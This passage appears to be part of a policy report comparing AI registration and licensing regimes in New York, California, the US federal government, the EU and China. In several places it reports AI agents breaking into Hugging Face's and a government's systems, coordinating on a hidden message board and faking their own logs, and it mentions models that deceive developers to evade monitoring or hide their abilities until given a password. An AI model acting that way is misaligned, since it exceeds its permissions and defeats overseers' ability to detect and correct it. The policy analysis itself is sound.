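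The penalty clause also has a drafting problem. It applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a filing, but the Act defines only "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". A judge would probably take the phrase to mean a frontier model that belongs to a large frontier developer, but a company could dispute that reading to delay paying the penalty.

### What New York learns about the models

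Other parts of the Act require some of the information that the register leaves out. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, giving the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their tests for catastrophic risk. They also send the office a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries are more useful to a regulator than a list of owners because they can cover models the public has never heard of.

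Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The definition is narrow, so losing control of a model or having its weights (its trained parameters) stolen counts only if this causes death or bodily injury. Companies must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

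If the RAISE Act had been in force in July 2026, the company whose agents broke into Hugging Face's systems might not have had to report the break-in to New York, since nobody was hurt. Its duty to report would have depended on whether the agents had deceived it and how much danger that revealed. New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but it applies only to incidents that companies must report.

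California's law took effect in January 2026 and requires nearly the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as New York's, but no disclosure statement. Illinois has a similar law that requires independent audits and starts in 2027. A company may therefore have to give several states the same kinds of documents about its models, though only New York asks for a list of its owners. This overlap is one reason companies and some members of Congress want a single federal rule.

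### A federal register, on paper

The FRONTIER Act would require AI developers to register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and pay fees that cover the cost of the register. Its registration clause, in the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, copies New York's almost item by item, including the 5 and 50 percent ownership tests and the three contacts. The Office of Rep. Trahan calls the published list a "public registry". As in New York, the registrar couldn't refuse a complete filing. A separate part of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency, but that power doesn't depend on registration.

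The bill has the same uncertainty about fines as New York's law, but the sums are far larger. The registration clause sets a fine of $10,000 a day. But that clause is part of section 4, and another clause fines developers that violate "this section" up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately. The table shows what a company would owe under the bill and under New York's law if it went a full year without filing, assuming revenue of $500 million to make the figures comparable.

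| Penalty | Cost of one year | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| New York, for not filing: $1,000 a day | $365,000 | 0.07% |
| New York, general penalty, if it applies: up to $1 million for a first violation | Up to $1 million | 0.2% |
| FRONTIER Act, for not registering: $10,000 a day | $3.65 million | 0.7% |
| FRONTIER Act, general penalty, if it applies: up to $1 million a day | Up to $365 million | 73% |

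A fine of 73 percent of revenue for a missing form seems absurd, and a court would probably conclude that Congress deliberately set a specific penalty for this violation. But the federal text helps the company less than New York's does, because the federal penalty applies on its face to the whole section, while New York's attorney general has to stretch the meaning of "transmit". Congress could remove the doubt with one sentence.

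The bill's definition of a critical safety incident is better than New York's. It includes any loss of control of a frontier model and any unauthorized access to its weights, even if no one is hurt. A breakout like the one in July would be much more likely to qualify.

### What would happen to New York's register?

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would also bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, or incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect minors, and set conditions for their own AI purchases.

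The federal bill's effect on New York's register is less clear than its effect on the rest of the RAISE Act. Section 9 of the bill mentions registration only in its part on auditing, which covers any requirement related to catastrophic risk that a developer obtain "certification, attestation, registration, accreditation, or other approval" in connection with developing or releasing a model. New York could reply that its register only collects names and addresses, that a company files a statement rather than obtaining an approval, and that an obligation dating from before the federal law isn't "new". The last argument is weak, because the sponsors plainly expect their bill to reach existing laws. The other two are stronger, and the register may be the part of New York's law most likely to survive.

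The bill could also leave the country without a compulsory register of AI developers for a year. Federal registration would begin a year after the bill became law at the earliest, but section 9, which overrides state law, has no starting date of its own. If the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, New York might have to stop enforcing its duties that day, while no company would have to join the federal register until March 1, 2028. Congress could easily fix this by having the override start when the federal duties do.

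The override has no end date either. An earlier draft by two of the same sponsors, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have limited it to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Congress would then have had to decide again after seeing how the federal rules worked.

None of this is law. The bill is a stand-alone piece of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Obernolte introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23 with five original cosponsors from both parties, Ripon Advance reports. By mid-September, the House had not voted on it. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

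Some New York legislators want to go further than their state's current law. StateScoop reports that the RAISE Act 2.0, introduced in October 2026, would give regulators more authority to examine how companies develop their models and could lead to limits on the computing power they use. The audits by state-licensed examiners, mentioned earlier, would leave the final decision with the company unless failing an audit had legal consequences. But if a company needed the state's consent to exceed a limit on computing power, it would in effect need a license for its largest training runs. The bill would also conflict directly with the federal FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from regulating in three areas, including compulsory outside audits.

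### The reporting duty that Washington gave up

The U.S. federal government has collected information on frontier models once. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry. The order applied to companies that were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. These companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, who held its weights, and how it performed in tests where experts tried to make it misbehave.

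The order also required anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second in a single data center with fast internal connections. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the order's other threshold, 10^26 operations, in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters are slower than their theoretical maximum, but the government would still know about any machine that could produce a frontier model within a few weeks.

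This duty was much closer to a register of models than the clause in the FRONTIER Act, because companies had to report what they were building and how well they were guarding it. Like the newer proposals, it gave the government no power to refuse. It was also easy to abolish. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, ending the duty after less than 15 months and before the Commerce Department had adopted its proposed rules for quarterly reports. A president could not revoke a statute like the FRONTIER Act without Congress, which is a good reason to create a register by statute.

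### The European Union's two lists

The EU's AI Act requires notification for powerful models and separately creates a database for sensitive uses of AI. The two measures have little in common, though people often discuss them together.

The notification duty covers general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, which usually means those above the 10^25 threshold. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model qualifying or of learning that it will. Since companies plan their computing needs well in advance, the two weeks can start before training has finished. The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and it covers models that American rules do not, such as the 200-billion-parameter one in the earlier table.

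A developer can attach an argument that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission may reject that argument, and it may also add a model to the systemic-risk category if the developer doesn't report it. Those decisions determine whether the developer has to follow the Act's stricter rules, such as testing the model for systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. The developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to train or release the model, so this is still registration. The Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, but it would do so after finding a problem.

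The notifications are not public, but Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. That list would be more informative than New York's list of companies because it would show which models the stricter rules apply to.

The database covers high-risk systems, such as AI used to screen job applicants, grade exams or decide who gets credit. Before selling such a system, the provider must enter its name and contact details, the system's purpose, and the countries where it is available. Public authorities that use one must register too. Anyone can search the database, except for a restricted section on policing, migration and border control. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a provider must also register a product in one of the sensitive areas even if it has concluded that the product isn't high-risk. This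 is a clever rule, because it lets regulators check companies that have exempted themselves.

The database has little to do with the danger that worries Bengio, because it includes systems based on their purpose, not their capability. Even a modest program that ranks job applications belongs in it, but the most capable chatbot is included only if somebody offers it for one of the listed purposes.

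The EU database is also late because the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties now start on December 2, 2027, for systems defined by their use, which are the ones that belong in the database. They start on August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as machinery. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models still have to notify the Commission, because the delay does not apply to them.

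In November 2026, after an OpenAI agent breached a government system, Australia announced plans for an AI safety regulator with binding rules for frontier developers, Chip Dispatch reported. The regulator could run a register, issue licenses or do neither, so it is too early to count Australia among the governments that register AI.

### China's filing system

China has the most experience with registering AI, and its system shows how a filing requirement can turn into something stricter. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, runs two procedures that foreign coverage often treats as one.

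The older one, in force since March 2022, covers recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video in an app. It applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. Within ten working days of launching, the company files its name, the type of algorithm, its use, and a report assessing its own security. The authorities then have 30 working days to either record the filing and issue a number, which the company must display, or explain what is missing. The service is already running by then, and incomplete paperwork is the only stated reason for not recording it. As written, the rules require registration in the sense used here, although the company files more than it would in New York. In January 2023, further rules extended the duty to software that generates text, images, audio or video.

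The newer procedure covers generative AI services such as chatbots. Since August 15, 2023, China's Interim Measures for generative AI have required services open to the public with the same potential influence to complete a security assessment as well as an algorithm filing. The Measures exclude models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore build an extremely capable model solely for its own research without filing anything under these rules. The rules in New York and the EU are broader in this respect.

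The assessment has pass marks. In a February 2024 technical document, since replaced by a national standard, a Chinese standards committee told companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. The first category of risk is content that violates "core socialist values", and others include discrimination, commercial violations and infringement of people's rights. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a developer can't pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics.

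The company submits its results to the regulator's provincial office, which forwards the application to the national office, and officials test the model themselves. This often takes several months, especially if the model fails and the company has to retrain it. Developers don't normally open a chatbot to the public during this process. Baidu, for example, unveiled Ernie Bot in March 2023 but didn't open it to everyone until August 31, after the regulator had cleared it and several competitors.

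According to official totals, the regulator had recorded 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, 238 of them new that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. Apps built on a model that has already been through the full process can use a simpler procedure, and local offices had recorded 105 such apps by the end of 2024. The totals leave out applications that failed or that companies withdrew, so they don't show how hard it is to get through the process.

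China's main procedure, *bei'an* ("putting on record"), is approval regulation in practice, although it takes the form of a filing and the law doesn't call it a license. Officials measure each public chatbot against set criteria, and the company waits for the result before launching. The simpler procedure for apps is closer to real registration, because the underlying model has already passed. The criteria mostly cover what a chatbot says to the public and would do little to stop a company from losing control of a model inside its own laboratory. China's experience is therefore better evidence that a government can test hundreds of AI products before release than that such testing prevents the disasters Bengio has in mind.

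## What can registration achieve without further rules?

A register gives officials information, which makes AI safer only if they act on it. The case for one is that it lets a government learn who is building advanced AI, contact them after an accident, target later rules better, and gain expertise. New York's register of names, owners and contacts is enough to identify the developers and whom to call. Targeting rules and building expertise mostly require a register of models with technical details, like the one McKernon and colleagues designed.

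| What officials want to do | With a list of companies | With a register of models as well |
|---|---|---|
| Know who is building advanced AI | They know the companies and their owners | They also know what each company has built and how large it is |
| Respond to an incident | They can call a named person the same day | They can also look up the model, if it is on the register |
| Write later rules | They know roughly how many companies a rule would affect | They can work out how many models a given threshold would cover |
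| Build expertise | They learn little | They can follow how size, training and test results change over the years |

The most thorough assessment of registration is *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a law review article by lawyers and computer scientists, mostly at Stanford. The article presents a register of models as groundwork for other measures, especially incident reporting. For example, when a bank and a hospital report similar failures in two products with different names, officials can connect the reports only if they can trace both products to the same registered model.

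Another suggestion is to borrow a practice from medicine, where researchers register a trial before they run it. An AI company that runs a safety test twenty times and publishes only the best result looks safer than it is. If it had to register each test in advance, along with the data and the scoring method, officials would know that nineteen results were missing.

But Guha and colleagues warn that registers cost money to run, and say their benefit is clearest when the information is used in a government decision. Cuéllar, one of the authors, had co-written the 2023 proposal for a national registry, so their objections are best read as a list of ways a register could go wrong.

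### Who should have to register?

Nobody can yet reliably say which models are dangerous enough to belong on a register. Researchers have no agreed way to measure catastrophic risk, so officials applying a rule based on it would have to guess which models it covers. A model's abilities can also grow after release, when people train it further, find better ways to prompt it, or connect it to other software. Test scores can mislead officials, because a model trained on the test questions will score too high, and a developer that wants to stay off the register could adjust its model to score low.

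Size and training compute are easier to measure, but they have the problems described earlier, and companies can design their products around a fixed limit. When the United States banned exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia made slower ones that stayed below the limit, which may still have partly served the government's purpose. But a developer that gets the same abilities from less compute can avoid registration without making its model any safer.

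The best reply is to decide who must register without trying to measure danger. The spending threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest would cover roughly five to ten American companies, and nobody would have to prove that their models are dangerous. A harmless company that had to register would spend a few hours on a form. This works well for a register of companies, but with a register of models, somebody still has to decide which models to list.

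Guha and colleagues also doubt that registering language models would do much to prevent biological attacks, because search engines and libraries offer similar information. They would consider controlling the laboratory materials instead. Their argument is a good one about chatbots that answer questions, and they may still be right about materials. But the argument does not apply to agents that break into other companies' computers by themselves, because search engines and libraries only provide information.

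### Can officials check what companies file?

Officials can check an address in minutes, but to check a developer's claim that its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, they would need access to the model, skilled testers, and the legal power to demand both. Guha and colleagues point out that regulators may have neither the authority nor the staff for such inspections.

Registration forms could be kept so short that officials can verify everything on them. New York comes close to this, but officials learn the least about danger from the facts that are easiest to verify. Inspection, as in the US register of pathogen laboratories, is a better approach, but it requires a further rule, so choosing it means accepting that registration isn't enough by itself. California is moving in this direction. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*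 (Governor of California, 2026), the state recently passed one law that sets up a framework for independent organizations to assess AI models, and another that creates a register of AI auditors.

The number of filings matters too. Hugging Face hosted more than 120,000 models when Guha and colleagues were writing. If one percent of them had to register, officials would have 1,200 filings to read and could easily miss the few important ones. A high threshold solves this problem, since even a small office can read ten filings, but the office would still need people who understand them.

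Legislators also have to decide who runs the register. If health, banking and transport agencies each keep their own, nobody may notice a fault that shows up in all three fields, but no single US agency has authority over every use of AI. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) favors incident reports and outside audits under government oversight, arguing that these would let a government learn about risks and check companies' claims without drastically expanding its own capacity.

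### Who bears the burden?

A filing that takes 40 hours of work is negligible for a company with 5,000 employees, but it uses a third of a three-person startup's working week. Guha and colleagues fear that heavy requirements would concentrate AI development in large organizations. They also note that much of what the public knows about large models comes from academic researchers and open-source projects. A register that slowed these researchers and projects could leave the government knowing less than before.

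This objection is the easiest to meet. New York's $500 million revenue threshold exempts startups and hobbyists, and its form requires little information that a large company doesn't already have. The objection would become serious again if legislators lowered the threshold to cover small, capable models, or expanded the form to include McKernon and colleagues' eleven items without exempting researchers.

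### What happened with other registers?

A register can work badly when nobody enforces it, as happened with clinical trials in the United States, where sponsors must record their results in a federal database. Guha and colleagues write that a study of a sample of trials, reported in January 2020, found that almost 55 percent violated the reporting rules. Late sponsors could be fined thousands of dollars a day, but officials had shied away from punishing anyone. New York's daily fine is smaller, so the state can't expect the amount alone to secure compliance.

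Medical journals did better without any legal power. In 2005, a group of leading journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered. Deborah Zarin and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the number of trials in the federal database rose by 73 percent between May and October of that year, from 13,153 to 22,714. AI developers need customers much as researchers need journals, so this is encouraging evidence that a ban on using unregistered models could get developers to register. But the journals were asking researchers to register trials, which is less work than reporting results. Getting AI companies to register may likewise be easier than keeping their entries accurate.

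The database was useful even while sponsors ignored the rules, because it let outsiders see whose results were missing. An AI register that only officials can read would not have this benefit.

The evidence from hedge funds is more favorable. Research by Colleen Honigsberg, a coauthor of Guha and colleagues' article, suggests that funds misreported less after they had to register. The article says that registration might likewise lead AI developers to improve their internal controls and testing. However, hedge fund advisers that register with the US Securities and Exchange Commission also become subject to its examinations, and the prospect of being examined may have contributed as much to the improvement as registration itself.

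### Will the dangerous companies file?

Supporters of registers usually argue that because failing to file is itself an offense, the authorities have a reason to act before anyone can prove that a model is dangerous. This is their reply to the common objection that honest companies will file and dangerous ones won't.

American law already requires people who act for foreign governments and other foreign principals to register with the Justice Department within ten days of agreeing to do that work. A willful violation can bring up to five years in prison, a $250,000 fine, or both. Prosecutors have to show that the person deliberately failed to register, but not that the work did any harm. New York's law would allow the same approach to AI companies, with a far smaller penalty.

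The earlier caveat, that officials must know whose filing to expect, matters less for frontier models. Training one takes thousands of chips, a large data center and a lot of electricity, all of which are hard to hide from suppliers. If officials know of ten companies that can afford this and nine have filed, they can start by questioning the tenth. They would have no such list of small groups that adapt downloaded models in private, so the objection holds for those groups.

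The incidents of 2026 also suggest that dangerous companies don't always hide, as the objection assumes they do. According to the news site Mission Local, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed cases in which their agents had acted without authorization. These are some of the best-known AI companies, and they would probably register on time. A register would have given officials a contact at the company after each incident, but it would not have helped prevent the incident.

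### What California learned from its safety reports

California has no register of AI developers, but its frontier AI law, SB 53, also relies on companies to file information. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office or the attorney general may pass those reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate" state agencies, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

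The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, assessed California's SB 53 in November 2026. Its report, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the law as an answer to a dilemma. Legislators who act too early may lock in policies that don't work, but waiting leaves the public exposed to serious risks. SB 53 therefore lets companies decide how to manage their risks, has them disclose the evidence, and relies on government to verify it. The report calls this a critical first step and says California still needs to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents and strengthen independent assessment. Cuéllar, one of the writers, now works at Anthropic, and Ball, an adviser on the report, now works at OpenAI. Both companies have an interest in how the law develops.

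The July break-in at Hugging Face shows that the report's concern about incidents is justified. Mission Local reports that during an internal test at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents found a hidden message board where agents were leaving notes for each other, and 700 of them joined the attack. At a hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law defines reportable incidents narrowly, as does New York's.

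The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators it had let in. OpenAI limited them to 18 days of events, although it had noticed irregular activity much earlier. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee responsible, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

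Verification is weak as well. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025), an advocacy group's critique, predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a similar case from September 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing. The group could make this accusation because the documents were supposed to be public. If OpenAI had owed them only to a confidential register, the public would not have known they were missing.

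A company that reports an incident may still not have kept the evidence. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) notes that state laws don't specify what investigation should follow or what records a developer has to keep. This gap is serious because the OpenAI agents faked parts of their own activity logs. Requiring companies to store logs where their agents can't alter them would probably help investigators more than adding several questions to a registration form.

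*California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, argues that incident reports let a state build rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. The principle is reasonable, but it depends on companies reporting those risks, and in the best-known case so far, the law did not require a report.

California responded mainly with powers that don't depend on filings. The attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and, in November, sued it, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). In August, OpenAI itself had asked the state to strengthen SB 53. Two days after news of the lawsuit, the governor recommended wider incident reporting, mandatory safety standards, independent testing and emergency shutdown powers. From 2027, the Office of Emergency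 Services must publish an anonymized annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, which should help the public judge whether the reports are useful.

### Sharing the reports and keeping them safe

A report about a dangerous model matters to every state where people could be harmed, but companies may file it in only one. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that New York share its confidential safety reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. The proposal fits New York's existing oversight structure because the state's AI office is part of its financial regulator.

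The reports most worth sharing would be the summaries of risks from models that companies use only internally. As Narayan notes, most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released, and the company had switched off some safeguards for the test. Officials in other states would have had little chance of knowing that such a model existed. If New York shared its summaries, those officials could at least ask the company about the model, even if their own state had no frontier AI law.

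Sharing the reports also creates more places to steal them from. New York's list of names and offices would be nearly useless to a thief, but a full register of models would hold the data center locations and test results that McKernon and colleagues wanted kept confidential. California exempts its incident reports from public records requests, which keeps them from journalists and competitors. Hackers could still steal them, and an OpenAI agent has already broken into an Australian government system.

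The best way for a register to protect sensitive information is to collect less of it. Hadfield and colleagues proposed leaving the models and data files with the developers, and a register could treat security plans and detailed test results the same way. It would record that a document exists and who is responsible for it, and officials would read the document at the company's offices. Reading it there would be slower than opening a file on their own computers and would require a legal right to enter and inspect, which registration alone does not provide.

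## How would a license to build or release advanced AI work?

If the law only requires registration, an official who finds a company's safety plan inadequate can do little about it. Under a licensing law, the company would have to wait until the official was satisfied. How well this protects people depends on what the company may do while it waits, because an AI model can cause damage long before it is released to the public.

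### Before training, before internal use, before release

Most later proposals for AI licenses resemble the one in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper with two dozen authors, some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It distinguishes a development license, which a developer would need before building a model, from a deployment license, which it would need before releasing one widely.

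A deployment license works like the approval of a new medicine. The company may develop and test whatever it likes, but it can't sell the product until it has shown that the product meets safety standards. Officials can examine a finished model, which makes their job easier. But someone could steal the model while the company waits for a decision. The company could also use the model internally for months, for example to design products that it then sells, without releasing the model itself.

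For these reasons, Anderljung and colleagues think a deployment license alone may be too weak for models that could do large-scale harm. A development license could require protection against theft, a log of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. Other fields already regulate things that are dangerous before anyone sells them. The pathogen laboratories mentioned earlier are one example, and experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate for test flights. As with early registration, the drawback is that officials have to rely on forecasts of the model's abilities, although they can inspect the company's security.

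Between training and release, developers let their own staff and hired testers use a model, which blurs the line between development and deployment. A law could therefore set a third checkpoint, before a company uses a trained model internally. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased model. A license for release would not have covered that model, but a license for internal use would have if the law counted tests as use.

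Anderljung and colleagues say licensing suits only the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation appear inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. The requirement for evidence of possible harm is easier to meet now. Bloomberg reported in Claims Journal (2026) that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials and business leaders. Whether other regulation is inadequate is harder to judge, because governments have barely tried the lighter rules. California's law is less than a year old, and New York's hasn't taken effect.

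### One application, from start to finish

The most detailed design for an AI license is *Certified Safe* (2024), which adapts the procedure the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to approve new types of aircraft. It is a form of approval regulation, because a company needs permission for each model. The regulator is a hypothetical Federal AI Administration within the Department of Energy. Suppose a company wants to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and offer it to the public as a chatbot.

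The company first talks to the regulator informally and reports how much computing power it plans to use. Models below 10^26 operations normally drop out at this point, although officials could include a smaller one with an unusual design. This model is well above the threshold, so a board of independent machine-learning experts and senior officials takes over the case. The company then applies for permission to train. Its application contains:

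- the model's design, its training data and how the company intends to offer it
- a timetable for training, including the number of operations
- forecasts of how the model will score on tests at set points during training, each with a margin of error
- the safety measures during training, which must be strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the forecast
- the security of the data centers and of anywhere else the company will keep the model.

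The forecasts matter most, because the level of security depends on them. For example, the company might predict that the model will score between 55 and 65 percent on a hacking test halfway through training. If the forecast is too high, the company has to pay for protection it doesn't need, and if it is too low, the company risks an interruption later. The board checks the reasoning behind the forecasts, confirms that the protective measures are in place, and authorizes the training run.

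Training takes several months, and the company tests saved copies of the model along the way. If the half-trained model scores 75 percent, the company must revise its later forecasts and may have to tighten security. The board can also stop the run, for instance if the model already matches the best in the world after a third of its training.

Meanwhile, officials and the company prepare the final examination. Officials lead the drafting of the requirements, and the company drafts a plan of tests to show that the model meets them. Aviation requirements are very specific. For example, a twin-engine airliner that has climbed to 400 feet after takeoff must be able to keep climbing at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent, and its emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes. Unusual designs get extra requirements, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them.

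After training, the company runs the tests itself, as aircraft makers and drug companies do. Officials watch some of them and repeat a sample, preferably without telling the company which ones they chose. They also have full access to the model and can run their own private tests. The burden of proof stays with the company, so a model whose safety remains in doubt doesn't get a license. The company has to show with "overwhelming confidence" that the model meets each requirement, and the board must then be satisfied that the requirements together justify release.

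Suppose the chatbot fails one requirement because it gives hackers too much help. The company can submit more evidence, retrain the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask for a narrower license to serve only security firms it has vetted. Anderljung and colleagues describe a similar range of outcomes. A harmless model needs no special restrictions, and one that testers can't fully assess might need close monitoring for about 12 months. If a model poses severe risks that its developer can't reduce, the developer should keep it secure and unreleased, and consider deleting it.

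The license states how the company may offer the model, and any other deployment is illegal. The company must report incidents, accept inspections, and help officials test the model again as people find new ways to make it more capable. The license doesn't need regular renewal, but the regulator can suspend or revoke it. Revoking it would work for a model on the company's servers but would be much less effective for an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

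### What the tests can't yet show

In some industries, regulators can set a numerical limit on risk. The FAA's rules for commercial space launches cap expected casualties from debris, toxic gas and blast at 0.0001. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that nobody can calculate such a figure for an AI model, because the field has no long record of accidents.

It is possible to measure how often a model fails a particular test. Suppose that a license required a model to give dangerous help in fewer than one in 10,000 attempts. A tester who saw no failures at all would need about 30,000 independent attempts to be 95 percent confident of this, because a model that failed exactly one time in 10,000 would still have a 5 percent chance of passing them all:

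(1 − 0.0001)^30,000 ≈ 0.05

A computer can run that many attempts fairly quickly. But the result holds only for attempts like the tester's, and a determined attacker will look for ones the tester didn't think of. Even if the result held for those attempts too, a million attempts a day would produce up to 100 successes.

*Certified Safe* rates two parts of the process as especially far from a solution: writing a complete list of requirements and showing that a model meets each of them. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a set of proposals for federal law, suggests that this had not changed by 2026. It says that policymakers lack reliable ways to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. OpenAI calls this potentially the most important safety issue of the coming decade. A license could forbid dangerous progress toward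 it, but officials would have no accepted test for such progress. OpenAI opposes giving the government power to block releases, so it has a reason to stress these gaps, but it also has better access to the evidence than almost anyone.

The other statement is *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. He proposes making a safety test compulsory only after it has proved "effective and robust", which implies that it hadn't yet done so. He also wants new versions of the tests perhaps every quarter. In the procedure above, officials and the company agree on the tests while the model is still training, so some could be out of date by the time anyone runs them.

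Testing can also be dangerous, as the Hugging Face attack during an OpenAI test showed. *Certified Safe* recommends a protected environment for dangerous experiments and relies on accurate records of the results, but OpenAI had neither in that test.

A company might also cheat. Volkswagen put software in 11 million diesel cars that reduced their emissions only during laboratory tests, and regulators found out when an employee told them against supervisors' instructions. Researchers have shown that a model can imitate a less capable one until someone enters a password. A company could also get a license for one model and secretly deploy another, or use an unlicensed model internally. *Certified Safe* treats such cheating as another problem without a good solution, though it recommends legal protection for employees who report it.

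According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a policy paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the government would have to do the testing at first because there is no independent private market for checking AI developers' safety yet.

### The licensing proposals of 2023 to 2025

Jason Matheny, chief executive of the research organization RAND, told a Senate committee in April 2023 that the United States needed "a licensing regime". He was mainly worried about powerful models reaching the country's competitors. As Anderljung and colleagues quote him, he wanted the government to be able to say that models above a certain size and capability "can't be freely shared around the world", and to require guarantees of security before deployment.

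Altman testified in May, proposing requirements for both developing and releasing models. In written answers to senators afterward, he supported risk assessments before deployment as part of licensing.

Later that month, Microsoft published *Governing AI*, a policy blueprint that also called for a new agency to license highly capable models. It proposed a second license for the data centers that run them, so that licensed models could run only in licensed data centers. If a developer refused to shut a model down, the government could act against the data center instead. The data center license would also favor companies that already own large, secure data centers, such as Microsoft.

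In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page framework for a law. An independent body would license developers on condition that they managed risks, tested models before deployment, controlled the quality of their data and reported incidents. It could also audit companies that applied. The framework confusingly says that developers should "register" with this body, under a heading that calls for licensing, but the conditions make it a licensing proposal.

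The senators' bill two years later, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, was narrower. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over their code, training data or model weights on request. The bill would ban them from deploying a model without taking part, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. It would secure access for the testers, but unlike a licensing law, it doesn't say that a model has to pass. A company that cooperated fully and got terrible results could still release its model, unless Congress adopted stricter rules later.

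### The proposals of 2026

OpenAI moved in a similar direction with its June 2026 blueprint, which would require the most capable models to undergo a government evaluation before release. The evaluator would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that already tests models by agreement with their developers. CAISI could recommend changes but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

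This falls far short of the license that Altman supported in 2023. It could still have some effect, because releasing a model a week after the government had publicly called it dangerous would be awkward for a company. But the proposal relies on embarrassment, which works best on companies with a reputation to protect. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a close reading that borrows the title of OpenAI's blueprint, notes that the blueprint appeared the day after a White House executive order on AI security. The administration had little interest in a licensing agency at the time. In May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had said that nobody in the White House wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs", according to The Star's *No new bureaucracy to police AI products in the US, Hassett says* (2026).

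In July, Hassabis proposed getting around this with a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). AI companies would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. The body would use scores on a set of tests to decide which models count as frontier models, so a small but very capable model would count even if it was trained with little compute.

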